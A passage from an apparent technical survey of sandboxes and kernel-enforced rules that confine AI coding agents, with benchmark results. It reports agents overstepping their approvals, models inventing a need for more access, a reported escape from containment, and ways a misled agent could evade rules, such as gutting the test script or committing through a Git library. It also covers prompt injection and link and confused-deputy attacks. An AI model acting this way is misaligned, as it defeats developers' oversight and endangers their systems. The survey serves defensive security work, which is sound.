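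Sandlock can collect a command's file changes in a separate folder, and the harness then applies or discards them. Like Caper's snapshots, this can undo damage only to files.

#### Tests and costs

Sandlock's developers measured it on a workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. They compared it with no sandbox and with Docker, using a trivial command, the Redis database and a test that sends a small message and waits for the reply:

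| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about a quarter fewer |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | about a quarter fewer |
| Median message and reply, with the supervisor checking each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

An extra 5 milliseconds is negligible for an agent, even one that runs dozens of commands a minute. The supervisor's 35 microseconds per exchange are also tiny compared with the time a download or model request takes.

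The Redis result is close to a best case, because with the default rules the kernel handles nearly all of the work without the supervisor. If the user wants the option to discard file changes, Sandlock's default method sends many file operations through the supervisor. None of the benchmarks measure this, and the slowdown could be much larger when installing a JavaScript project's packages, because that can write thousands of small files.

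All ten checks of Sandlock's limits gave the expected result. They covered ordinary operations, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, but not escape attempts by an attacker who knew the design. Sandlock's memory limits are meant for accidental overuse, and *Sandlock* recommends stronger kernel controls against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources. Python, Node.js, `make` and the test runner pytest worked unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

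### How Codex, Zed and Nono apply these mechanisms

Nono is an open-source sandbox for agents, created by Luke Hinds, who also built the software-signing project Sigstore. Help Net Security's *Nono* reports that it can give each tool call its own file access, network access and credentials, which expire when the call ends. Like Codex and Zed, it uses a different mechanism on each platform:

| Platform | Codex | Zed | Nono |
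|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Bubblewrap | Landlock |
| Windows | its own sandbox, or the Linux one in WSL2 | Bubblewrap in WSL | Landlock in WSL2 |

WSL, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, runs Linux programs on a Windows computer.

Codex and Zed let commands read most of the disk by default. This keeps developer tools working, since they load libraries and settings from many places on the disk. Protecting the developer's secrets therefore depends on the network limit, which is on by default in both products.

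#### Network proxies

When a user allows particular hosts, Codex and Zed send the traffic through a proxy that checks each destination. The sandbox must block the command's other routes to the network. On Linux, Codex runs the command in a network namespace with no outside access and bridges that namespace to the proxy. Once the bridge is running, a seccomp filter stops the command from creating new local sockets. In Zed, a program that ignores the proxy settings, such as SSH, may fail to connect, which is inconvenient but safe.

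The proxy also has a check-and-use problem. An attacker who controls a host name can point it to a harmless address during the check and to a machine on the developer's private network a moment later. OpenAI says that Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because Codex doesn't keep the address it checked. Sandlock keeps the address, and as a result doesn't support patterns such as `*.example.com`, which Codex and Zed accept.

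#### Credentials outside the sandbox

File and network limits don't protect a password that a command already has in its environment variables. Nono instead gives the command a stand-in credential that is useless elsewhere. When the command sends a request to an approved service, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real credential, for example from the system's keychain, and inserts it. An attacker who plants instructions could still make the agent misuse the approved service during the call, but couldn't steal the real credential for later use.

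Codex's cloud version takes a simpler approach and splits the work into two phases. Setup scripts can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, runs the agent offline. This works well for the test-and-download job if the developer knows about the missing package in advance, but an agent that discovers it halfway through can't return to the setup phase on its own.

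#### When the mechanism is unavailable

A sandbox can fail to start if Bubblewrap is missing or the system forbids ordinary users to create namespaces. Ubuntu restricts namespace creation because attackers have used namespaces to exploit the kernel, but its AppArmor policy makes an exception for the system's copy of Bubblewrap. After Codex switched to a bundled copy, commands began to fail on machines with this restriction, so OpenAI changed Codex to use the system's copy when available.

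If Bubblewrap is missing, Codex uses its bundled copy and shows a warning at startup. Codex also warns if it can't create the namespaces. On WSL 1, which can't run Bubblewrap, Codex rejects commands that need the sandbox. Zed may instead run the command without a sandbox and add a warning to the command's output. By the time anyone reads the warning, the command has run with all the developer's privileges. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require the command to stop and the user to decide.

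The two companies also suggest different fixes for Ubuntu. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that turns off Ubuntu's namespace restriction for the whole machine. Zed recommends installing an AppArmor profile that exempts only Bubblewrap, which is better because every other program stays restricted.

Zed will not use an older kind of Bubblewrap that runs as root. The model influences some of the arguments Zed passes to Bubblewrap, so a bug in that version could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

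### Codex's sandbox on Windows

Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows has no ready-made tool that suits a coding agent. AppContainer, its built-in sandbox for apps, works for a program whose needs are known in advance, but an agent may run Git, Python or any build tool. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop, cut off from the developer's files and tools, and Home editions don't include it. OpenAI also rejected integrity levels because it would have had to lower the workspace's level.

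OpenAI instead combined several older Windows features. Codex creates an artificial identity called `sandbox-write`, which belongs to no user, and gives it permission to write to the workspace. It then starts each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice:

**permitted writes = writes allowed to the user ∩ writes allowed to the token's listed identities**

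The list contains `sandbox-write`, the login session and the group Everyone. A test can write to the workspace because both checks pass. It normally can't change the developer's startup files, because only the user has permission to write to them and the user isn't on the list.

Restricting network access was harder. The first version set environment variables that directed programs to a nonexistent proxy. This stopped common tools such as Git, but any program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Windows Firewall would have been stronger, but its rules could target only a program or a user, not a restricted token. Codex now creates two local users, one that the firewall blocks and one that it doesn't, and runs each command as one of them. As on Linux, a command that needs the network has to start as a new process with different privileges.

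An administrator must approve the creation of the users and firewall rules during setup. Windows stops users from reading each other's profile folders, so Codex gives the new users read access to the developer's folder to keep development tools working. This removes a protection that a separate user would otherwise have provided for private files.

### OpenShell's fixed file rules and adjustable network rules

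NVIDIA's OpenShell sandboxes both the agent and the commands it runs. Landlock enforces the file rules, which are set when the sandbox is created. By default, the agent can read system folders and write only to `/sandbox` and `/tmp`. Seccomp blocks dangerous system calls, and a network namespace sends all outgoing traffic to a proxy, which denies any traffic that no rule allows. Red Hat offers OpenShell as an early preview in its OpenShift AI platform.

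Because the proxy enforces the network rules from outside the agent's process, an administrator can change them while the agent runs. OpenShell uses this to handle requests for more access. If the download tries to reach the registry, the proxy returns an error containing the missing rule and instructions for proposing it. The agent submits a proposal for that host, and a developer approves or rejects it from outside the sandbox. The proxy's error is a much better prompt for a request than Cursor's old suggestion to ask for all permissions after any failure.

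OpenShell can also approve low-risk proposals automatically. A program first checks four things:

- whether the rule would reach internal addresses, including those where cloud servers keep their credentials
- whether it would open a connection that the proxy can't inspect to a host for which the agent has credentials
- whether it would let a program use credentials at a new destination
- whether it would allow a new kind of web request to a host where the program already uses credentials

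The proposal takes effect only if all four answers are no. The checks don't use the agent's explanation, so a persuasive justification can't help a dangerous rule pass. However, they mostly cover credentials, so a rule that lets the agent send source code to an unfamiliar website might pass all four.

Like every other mechanism here, OpenShell is limited by its dependence on the kernel. Red Hat tested it against an attempt to send secrets to an outside server and an exploit for a real kernel bug. OpenShell stopped only the attempt to send secrets, a virtual machine with its own kernel stopped only the exploit, and the two together stopped both. For a developer's own project, OpenShell on an up-to-date kernel is probably enough. A company that runs agents for many customers on shared machines should add the virtual machine.

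### Self-restriction compared with labels

Self-restriction suits tool calls better than labels do. A harness can let `npm test` access the workspace but not the network, then let the next command access one more folder, with nothing to clean up afterwards. With SELinux, an administrator would have to define a domain for each combination of permissions in advance.

Landlock and Bubblewrap restrict access to files by location, so if somebody moves an SSH key into the workspace, the next test can read it. SELinux restricts access by label, and a file normally keeps its label when moved, so the tests still couldn't read the key.

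The lack of a record matters even more for files the agent writes. Zed gives the example of an agent adding a macro to a Rust project. A macro is code that runs while other tools process the program, and the editor's language server runs it outside the sandbox. An agent can also create a nested Git repository whose settings name a program to run. Some developers' terminals call Git every time they display a prompt, so the program could start without the developer typing anything. A label could mark these files as written by an agent, and a central policy could stop other programs from running them, provided those programs were also confined. Self-restriction can't do this, because the language server and the terminal never restricted themselves.

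A self-imposed restriction also depends on the harness to apply it. A developer can turn off the sandbox in Codex or Zed, or use a tool that has none, unless an administrator controls those settings. A mandatory policy applies whichever tool the developer picks.

The two approaches combine easily because Landlock can only add to the restrictions set by SELinux or AppArmor. A process needs permission from both Landlock and the label-based system. An organisation could use labels for a few permanent rules, such as keeping agents away from SSH keys, and let the harness set narrower limits for each command.

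## Rules an agent writes for itself and the kernel enforces

Labels and sandboxes limit what a process can reach, but many instructions that developers give coding agents are about order, such as running the tests before committing. A list of permitted files and hosts can't express this, because whether `git commit` is allowed depends on whether the tests have already run. ActPlane, a system by Zheng and colleagues, lets an agent write such rules itself, and the Linux kernel enforces them on every process the agent starts.

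### Why the agent writes the rules

Zheng's team studied the rules for agents in 64 software repositories. Of the rules whose effects are visible to the operating system, 73.6% needed knowledge of the project or the task before anyone could make them concrete. A typical rule is "Run the tests before committing", where the command is `npm test` in one project and `go test ./...` in another, and somebody has to decide which edits make an old test result out of date. An administrator who writes rules for a whole company can't fill in these details, but an agent that has read the project usually can.

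A Codex agent using GPT-5.5 translated all 607 enforceable rules from the study into ActPlane's language for about 3 cents each, compared with an estimated $11 for an engineer. All of them compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. That shows the language is easy for a model to write, but a rule that compiles can still be too broad or too narrow.

Progent's policies are also drafted by a model, but they apply to tool calls. ActPlane's apply to whatever the resulting processes do.

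### The parts of a rule

Here is a rule for a JavaScript project whose code is in `src`:

```
source AGENT = exec "codex"

rule test-before-commit:
  block exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0 since write "src/**"
  because "Run npm test, then commit."
```

The first line defines a source, which gives the label `AGENT` to any process that runs `codex`. A source can also be a file or a network address. The rule's target is `git` with the argument `commit`, and its effect is to block that program from starting. The condition limits the rule to processes labelled `AGENT` and makes an exception if `npm test` has succeeded since the last change to `src`. The last line gives the reason, which ActPlane passes to the agent when the rule applies.

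A rule can have one of three effects. `block` refuses the action, `kill` ends the process, and `notify` lets the action go ahead but sends the agent a reminder. In the 607 translated rules, 66% of the clauses used `notify`, so most of what developers ask of agents is advice and doesn't affect privileges.

### Running the rule inside the kernel

ActPlane uses eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small programs into a running kernel. As Galletta (2026) explains in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, the kernel first checks each program and rejects it if, for example, it contains an endless loop or reads memory outside its bounds. An accepted program can't crash or hang the kernel. It attaches to a hook, a point where the kernel runs it, and can store information between runs in tables called maps.

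Whether a rule can block an operation depends on the hook it uses. Hooks in the security framework that SELinux uses run before an operation completes, so a program attached to one can refuse the operation. Tracepoints run after the event, when it is too late to refuse. Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) describes the security hooks as a way for privileged users to set mandatory access control for the whole system.

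ActPlane compiles its rules into a compact table, which its eBPF programs check at each event. The table holds up to 128 rules, and the largest repository in the study had 66. Loading the table requires root access or equivalent privileges, after which ActPlane starts the agent as the ordinary user. If the machine doesn't have the blocking hooks enabled, ActPlane can only send a notification or kill the process when a rule is broken. Killing `git` just after it starts is nearly as good as blocking it, but killing a process for deleting a file doesn't prevent the deletion.

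### Labels that spread through processes and files

The `AGENT` label would be of little use if it stayed on one process. A new process inherits its parent's labels and keeps them when it runs another program. A process that writes to a file passes its labels to the file, and a process that reads the file picks them up:

**labels after reading = labels of the process ∪ labels of the file**

Suppose a second source puts the label `SECRET` on a project's `.env` file, which holds passwords. A test reads `.env` and copies a password into `notes.txt`. Later, another command reads `notes.txt` and tries to connect to an outside server. That command never opened `.env`, but it has the `SECRET` label, so a rule against network connections by `SECRET` processes applies to it. SEAgent's graph does the same for tool calls. ActPlane extends the idea to programs the harness never handled.

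A monitor that keeps a separate history for each process would miss this. Galletta's own system, BPFENCE, can kill a process that reads an SSH key, connects to port 22 and then starts another program. But it relies on attackers not splitting those steps across several processes. Coding agents routinely split their work this way without meaning to, because each command normally runs in a new process.

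The drawback is that labels spread too far. A test that reads one harmless setting from `.env` gets the `SECRET` label, and so does every file it writes afterwards and every process that reads those files. This does little harm in a system that only keeps records. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rules to record where an agent's data went, without blocking anything, and the recording slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. But when labels control access, an unnecessary label stops legitimate work. Labels that rise automatically can also leak secrets themselves, a subtler problem that Krohn and Tromer describe in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*.

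### Testing before committing, step by step

With the example rule loaded, these sequences have the following results:

| The agent's actions, in order | Result |
|---|---|
| edits `src/cart.js`, commits | blocked |
| edits `src/cart.js`, tests pass, commits | allowed |
| edits `src/cart.js`, tests fail, commits | blocked |
| edits `src/cart.js`, tests pass, edits it again, commits | blocked |
| tests pass, edits only the README, commits | allowed |
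| edits `src/cart.js`, runs `release.sh`, which commits | blocked |

In the third row, the words `exits 0` require the tests to succeed. A similar example in ActPlane's documentation leaves them out, so even a failed test run would permit the commit.

In the last row, the harness receives only the command `sh release.sh`, which doesn't mention Git. A check on the tool call would probably let it through. But the shell inherits the `AGENT` label and passes it on to the process that tries to run `git commit`. The hook runs at that point, finds no successful test since the edit, and returns an error. The result is the same if a Makefile or a chain of several scripts runs the commit.

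An error such as "operation not permitted" gives the model little idea of what to do next. ActPlane therefore saves the rule's reason, and a small program connected to the harness adds it to the conversation. The agent can then run the tests and try again.

### Why a new rule can't loosen an inherited one

ActPlane groups processes into domains, each covering a process and everything it starts. (These have nothing to do with SELinux's domains.) Rules loaded before the agent starts belong to a higher domain, and the agent can't change them. Rules that the agent adds while running bind only its own part of the process tree:

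**rules for a subtree = inherited rules + rules added there**

A rule can forbid an action but never grant one, so adding rules can only reduce what a process may do, as with Landlock layers. Exceptions are the weak point, because if an inherited rule exempts processes with a certain label, an agent might try to create that label for itself. A checker inside the kernel rejects any update that would do this, or that would change or remove an inherited rule.

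An agent can, however, switch off ActPlane rules it wrote for itself, whereas a process using Landlock can't undo even its own restrictions. A self-written rule helps an agent that might forget an instruction during a long session, but it doesn't bind one that later reads planted text and tries to remove the rule. Only inherited rules protect against prompt injection. An agent can still usefully write rules for a sub-agent before sending it to read web pages, because the sub-agent can't remove them.

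Updates during a session don't yet support conditions about order, so someone has to load the example rule before the agent starts.

### How well ActPlane works

Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from 15 repositories and had an agent prepare five short scenarios for each. Two followed the rule and three broke it, one directly, one through a script and one through a harmless-looking file such as a build configuration. A separate model translated the rules for ActPlane without seeing the scenarios. The tested agent could take up to five more steps after any intervention, and a model then judged whether it had returned to following the rule.

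| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns check each tool call | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks information between tools | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without its reasons | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's result is 2.0 to 2.3 times better than those of the three other systems, and 3.2 times better than that of a version of itself that gives no reasons. The advantage over the other systems came mostly from the scripts and the harmless-looking files. The systems that check tool calls caught almost none of the violations hidden in such files.

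The version without reasons detected nearly as many violations as the full version, but the agent corrected the problem in only 31% of those cases, compared with 98% when it received the reason. This is a strong argument for explaining refusals, in ordinary sandboxes too. The result is weaker evidence about security, because the score measures whether the agent cooperates, and an agent under an attacker's control may not.

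ActPlane also disturbed almost a quarter of the compliant runs, nearly always because the translated rule was too broad. Most of these disturbances were probably reminders, since they almost disappeared when the reasons were turned off. After the translating model revised its rules once using the 28 missed violations, the new rules corrected 26 of them in a repeat test. This shows that the rules can be repaired, but the test reused the same scenarios, so it doesn't show how well the revised rules would work on new cases.

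#### Unsafe requests

The second main test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace tasks in which the agent is told to do something with a harmful side effect, such as sending out passwords or wiping a system's configuration. Before each task, a model read the description and wrote ActPlane rules, which the tested agent couldn't change. The agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks without ActPlane, and the kernel stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those (74%) when ActPlane was used. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it.

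These tasks favoured ActPlane because their descriptions usually included the harmful request, so the model writing the rules could often identify the file or command to protect. With prompt injection, the harmful instruction arrives later, in a web page or email that the rule writer never had, so the 74% doesn't measure protection against injection. The 28 failures included harmful chat messages, harmful text in files, and changes inside a separate service that ActPlane's hooks don't cover.

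#### Coding tasks and speed

On 21 coding tasks chosen because they contained rules an operating system can enforce, ActPlane raised the score for following the user's request by 9.9 points compared with no enforcement. The agent adjusted its rules 110 times during the tasks. The sample is small, but the result suggests that agents can use self-written rules without hindering their own work.

ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. A build of the Linux kernel, which starts many programs and opens many files, took 6.5% longer, and the overhead stayed below 8.4% with 100 rules. No rule applied during these tests, so the results exclude the time an agent loses when a rule stops it.

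### ContractWarden: a person authorises the rules

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, use similar machinery but leave the decision to a person. Someone first lists the files and folders that matter, called assets. A model may suggest how the task should treat each one, but a person has to confirm every choice:

| Choice | Effect on the task's processes |
|---|---|
| `allow` | no added restriction |
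| `deny` | can't open, create, rename or delete the asset |
| `no_egress` | can read the asset, but can't use the network afterwards |

For running a project's tests, a developer might choose `allow` for the source code, `deny` for `~/.ssh` and `no_egress` for a payment key that the tests need. ContractWarden rejects a contract that leaves out a listed asset or names one twice.

It then creates the task's first process but holds it at a gate so that none of the task's code can run yet. A privileged program installs the contract in the kernel, attaches it to that process and reads it back to check it. The gate opens only after this check succeeds. If any step fails, the task doesn't start, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

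Suppose hidden code in a test connects to an attacker's server and then reads the payment key. The kernel permits the read and marks the process as `no_egress` in the same step. The connection is already open, but ContractWarden also checks each attempt to send data, so the next attempt fails. If the code writes the key to a temporary file or passes it through a pipe, any process that reads it gets the mark too. Renaming the key file or linking to it doesn't avoid the mark, because the kernel identifies the file by its internal number. As in ActPlane, no process can remove its own mark.

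The mark blocks all outside connections because ContractWarden can't make exceptions for particular hosts. This could end the session of an agent that uses a remote model. If the harness belongs to the task and reads a marked command's output through a pipe, the harness becomes marked too and can no longer contact the model. The block would be correct in a strict sense, since sending the output to the model would take the data off the machine. A developer could avoid this only by keeping the harness outside the task or keeping files that trigger the mark away from the agent.

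#### Tests and costs

The researchers tested 19 properties, such as whether a mark survives a pipe and whether a failed installation keeps the task from starting. They ran each test 30 times, and all 570 runs passed. This is good evidence that the kernel does what the contract specifies along the tested paths. The researchers didn't test any users, so the tests don't show how well people write contracts.

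ActPlane was also tested once on each of the 19 properties. It passed nine, failed three, and gave partial or not directly comparable results on the other seven. One reason it didn't pass them all is that it doesn't check each send, so a process that connects before reading a secret can still send the secret out. The properties come from ContractWarden's design and leave out most of what ActPlane does with the order of events, so the count is not a fair ranking of the two.

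The comparison of speed used programs that do almost nothing except open, read and close files:

| Slowdown | ContractWarden | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| In a virtual machine | 12% to 13% | 33% to 61% |
| On a physical computer | 36% to 62% | 137% to 179% |

These figures are much higher than the 1.9% to 8.4% that ActPlane's developers measured, but file operations are a small part of an agent's work. In a separate test, ContractWarden added about a quarter of a second in total to a million rounds of opening, reading and closing a file. A user probably wouldn't notice that in a session where each model response takes several seconds. The researchers have not yet measured ContractWarden with a real agent.

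### What each system trusts

ContractWarden depends on the person who confirms the contract. It doesn't protect assets that nobody listed, and it enforces an `allow` even if that `allow` is wrong. People aren't especially good at this kind of decision. In Yan's study of permission policies, participants who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer excess actions than those who judged every action. Confirming one short contract per task should at least be less tiring than answering dozens of prompts.

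ActPlane's protection depends on whoever writes the inherited rules. A model can write them, as in the test on unsafe requests, provided it does so before planted text can reach it. In Progent, too, the first policy provided most of the protection.

Both systems trust the kernel, but in *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) want to rely on it less. They assume that agents "will eventually be lured to become malicious" and can attack any security mechanism. Their design therefore puts a second, smaller kernel between the agent and the real one, and uses eBPF to intercept system calls. It also has a rule much like `no_egress`, which closes outgoing connections once the agent has read a sensitive file.

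### What a misled agent can still do

An agent could easily get around the example rule on purpose. It could edit `package.json` so that `npm test` does nothing and succeeds. That file is outside `src`, so the empty test run would permit the commit. Or it could write a short program that creates the commit through a Git library and never runs `git`. A rule against editing `package.json` would prevent the first workaround, but it would also block legitimate changes. Rules that protect a particular file are generally harder to evade than rules that name a program, because there are many ways to do what a program does.

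Under ContractWarden, a misled agent can do anything with assets marked `allow`. It could delete the source code or upload it to a stranger's server without breaking the contract. A sandbox that limits the network to a few hosts would stop the upload. The ContractWarden paper therefore suggests combining the system with a container or Landlock.

### Rules that neither system can express

ActPlane targets rules about single actions and sequences of actions, which made up 45% of the rules in the repository study. Many of the others concern content, such as how code should be written, and Zheng's team leaves those to tools that analyse the code. ContractWarden's three choices are much narrower, so it can't require tests before a commit or limit a task to one website.

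Like other checks in the kernel, neither can determine whether an action is what the user wanted. For example, installing `dayjs` and installing a malicious package with a similar name both start npm, contact the registry and write to the same folders. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, concludes that kernel enforcement suits fixed prohibitions and should back up checks that use the user's request and the session so far.

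## How a declared privilege level is abused

Other software acts on a declared privilege level, so a declaration becomes dangerous when it differs from the resulting access and nothing in the system detects the difference. This can happen in six main ways, several of which don't need an attacker. For example, *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) found that in many test runs Claude Code did more than the user had approved, even though nobody had planted instructions for the model to read.

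### A misled model understates a risk or invents a need

If a web page misleads an agent that is running a project's tests, the model might declare that a destructive command is low-risk, or that the tests need network access when they don't. The harness can check the declaration's format but not whether it is true, because that depends on what the task requires, and most of the harness's information about the task comes from the model.

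If someone approves access based on an invented need, the sandbox will work as designed but enforce the wrong limits. Zed warns that once a user grants write access to the home directory, its sandbox won't stop the agent from tampering with the login keys there.

The text that accompanies a request can also be incomplete. Claude Code's model writes a short description of each shell command for the approval prompt. In 2 of Wang's 20 runs, the description left out the name of the file the command touched. Wang only checked for words from the file's name, so the result doesn't show how often a description would mislead a reader.

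A model may also invent a need without outside influence, because more access would help it finish its task. Ziv Karliner, who runs the security firm Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that a model's belief that an action would help "cannot confer permission to take it". Karliner was responding to an incident in which models under evaluation at OpenAI escaped containment and compromised systems at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

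The remedy is to judge the requested action and give little weight to the model's account of it. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) presents a sandbox in which the agent states its intent with every request. A human reviewer can read the stated intent, but the program that applies the rules does not use it. Commey acknowledges that the text could still persuade the reviewer.

OpenAI's Auto-review also avoids relying on the requesting model by having a separate agent make the decision. OpenHands uses the highest of several risk ratings, so the model can add checks but not remove them.

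### A service believes what the caller claims

Many services let a client, when it connects, list its scopes, which are the kinds of operation it wants to perform. This is useful because a program that only displays logs is safer with a read-only connection. But a service is mistaken if it treats the list as proof of what the client is allowed to do.

A service can easily make the mistake of trusting the privilege level a client declares, because it has often checked something else about the client. A correct shared password proves that the client knows the password, but it doesn't identify the client or show what an administrator has approved for it. OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, had several flaws of this kind in 2026, from OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) in March to GitLab's *GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr* (2026) in July.

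OpenClaw's fixes added the missing check. According to Mondoo's *Gateway Backend Reconnect lets Non-Admin Operator Scopes Self-Claim operator.admin*, a client that reconnects and requests more than its approved scopes must now go through pairing again, the step that registers a client with the server. Mondoo also describes a fix that makes the server discard certain claimed scopes if they aren't tied to a verified identity. The general rule is:

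**scopes granted = scopes requested ∩ scopes approved for the verified caller**

Here too, a client gets only the privileges that it declares and that its ceiling allows, but the ceiling must be based on a verified identity. A client that could choose its own identity could claim the one with the highest ceiling.

The same problem exists on a single computer, where any program running under the developer's account can usually contact the developer's other programs. Commey's system therefore requires each agent to sign its requests with a private key and rejects copies of earlier requests. Three more attacks succeeded when Commey turned off the signature check, and two more succeeded without the protection against copied requests.

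### A rule checks a name and the action reaches another object

People write policies in terms of names, such as "don't read `.env`" or "allow `git status`", but the operating system acts on objects, such as the file a path leads to at that moment. If `config.txt` is a link to `.env`, a rule that checks only the name will let a process read `.env`. Similarly, a rule may allow a Git command because it normally just displays information, even though one of its options can write a file. The declaration is literally correct in both cases, so checking it more carefully wouldn't help.

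A harness can also guard one route to an object and leave another open. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code points out that the built-in file tools and the shell reach the same files but have separate controls. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop the built-in Read tool, and the sandbox's list of permitted domains doesn't limit the built-in web tool. An administrator who wants to protect a key has to block both the shell and the built-in tools from reading it.

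#### Approvals that leave out effects

An approval can identify a command correctly and still omit much of what the command does. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approvals with records of what happened when the commands ran, sorting the effects into six types, such as changing files and using the network. Judged only by what they explicitly listed, 40 of the 111 approvals omitted at least one type of effect. That number fell to 17 when the researchers added general knowledge of each command, such as that installing packages writes files, and to 13 when they also used configuration files available before the run.

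A rule based only on the approval cannot solve this completely. Two projects can produce identical approvals for `npm install` even if only one of them runs a hostile script, and the rule has to treat both the same way.

Zhang and colleagues predict a command's effects from the project's files and attach the prediction to the request before anyone approves it. On 17 held-out workflows, 13 predictions were exactly right, compared with 9 based on the command alone. The number of effects missing from the approvals fell from 10 to 3. The predictions would help a person decide whether to approve a request, but three missed effects in 17 workflows are too many for a security boundary. A sandbox is more dependable because a process without network access can't have an unexpected network effect.

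#### Object-bound confinement

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), is built on the rule that a check must authorise the object an action will use, and the action may use only that object. Commey assumes an attacker already controls the model and its harness. Both run in a sandbox with no direct access to the network, other programs or the contents of the workspace. They can only send requests to a broker, a trusted program outside the sandbox.

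Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is a link to `.env`:

1. The broker checks the signature to establish which agent sent the request.
2. It follows the link to `.env` and notes the number that identifies that file on the disk.
3. It applies the policy to `.env`. By default, reading a file that probably contains passwords requires a person's approval.
4. The reviewer sees a request to read `.env`, although the agent asked for `config.txt`.
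5. After the approval, the agent repeats the request. The broker finds the file again, opening one folder at a time and refusing to follow any link that has appeared on the way. It reads the file only if the number still matches.

The broker also starts all of the agent's programs in a Seatbelt sandbox generated from the same policy, so a script can't read `.env` on the agent's behalf. Running programs can't request approval, so the sandbox denies any action that would require it.

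#### How well ZTAC works

Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks and checked whether each one achieved its goal, for example whether a secret reached a server. A separate set of harmless operations and longer workflows tested whether an agent could still do its job:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Operations completed, of 46 | Workflows completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 46 | 7 |
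| List of allowed tools | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list and a command sandbox | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC's broker, with the agent itself unconfined | 12 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 43 | 4 |

Two attacks beat the full ZTAC system, both by sending a disguised secret to a server that the policy allowed. ZTAC blocked 58 of the others and held 14 for a reviewer. Those 14 count as stopped because nobody reviewed them in the test, but reviewers would probably approve some of them in practice. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, although they couldn't see which file the action would really reach, as they could have with ZTAC.

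The command sandbox row probably understates how much current products protect. Commey's version protects no files inside the workspace, whereas Codex keeps some of them read-only.

Commey also removed the defences one at a time. Removing the approval requirement let through 18 more attacks, removing the policy from the programs' sandboxes let through 7, and checking the requested name instead of the real file let through 5. However, approval gives little protection if the reviewer sees the wrong name.

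While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of which were gaps between a name and the object it referred to. In one, an approval to read a harmless file remained valid after a link was redirected to a secret file. The seven gaps are good evidence that such flaws are hard to avoid, even for someone looking for them. Because the same person designed the attacks and the defence, the two successful attacks out of 74 don't show much about how ZTAC would hold up against an attacker with new ideas.

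ZTAC adds about 4 milliseconds to a request and 18 to starting Python, which an agent's user wouldn't notice. The bigger drawback is that it forbids programs from starting other programs, so a workflow whose build needed to do so failed. `npm test` would fail for the same reason. Commey suggests that cgroups, a Linux feature for managing a group of processes together, could make it safe to lift this restriction, but hasn't built that version.

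### A confined process leaves work for a more privileged program

A sandboxed command may stay within its declared access and still cause harm by writing a workspace file that the developer's editor later runs outside the sandbox, making the editor a confused deputy.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* warns that an agent could alter a code-formatting tool installed in the project. If the developer's editor runs that tool on every save, the next save runs the altered code outside the sandbox. Git often ignores the folder that holds installed packages, so the change might not appear in its list of modified files. In Zed's simpler example, the agent edits a Makefile, a file of build instructions, and the developer then runs it from an ordinary terminal.

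One defence is to stop the agent from writing files that other programs run automatically. Codex keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only for this reason. ZTAC's default policy also covers editor tasks, scripts that start on certain events, and the files that make Git treat a folder as a repository. It identifies repositories by those files rather than by folder name, because Git accepts a repository folder under any name. All eight attacks of this kind succeeded against Commey's command sandbox, while ZTAC blocked three and held five for review.

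Such a list of rules is never complete. Commey notes that each new tool may need a new rule, and that no rule can cover a Makefile or a test, because editing those is part of the agent's job.

A second defence is to confine the programs that run the files later. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire editor and everything it starts, but current products fall well short. In Claude Code, for example, hooks (commands that run automatically on certain events), language servers and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. For the example job, the developer could at least run the tests by hand in the same kind of sandbox as the agent. The `codex sandbox` command in Codex, intended for testing, can do this.

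Zed also suggests turning off language servers that execute project code and reviewing changes before committing them. Review is the only defence that works for files the agent must be able to edit, but it has to happen before anything runs those files. A review based on Git's list would also miss the altered formatter.

### A grant outlasts or outgrows its reason

A person approves a particular command for a particular purpose, with certain limits. If the harness records only that the person approved it, it can't check later whether those conditions still hold. Before Bolin's fix, scripts in Codex's skills could lose their declared limits this way.

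Wang measured how often Claude Code went ahead without asking again when something differed from the original approval:

| What was different | Runs in which Claude Code went ahead |
|---|---|
| A later session used a saved rule | 20 of 20 |
| A subagent ran a command approved for the main agent | 18 of 19 |
| The approved test command read a file that the rule didn't mention | 20 of 20 |
| The approved command name led to a different program | 20 of 20 |
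| The approved commit included an extra file | 9 of 20 |
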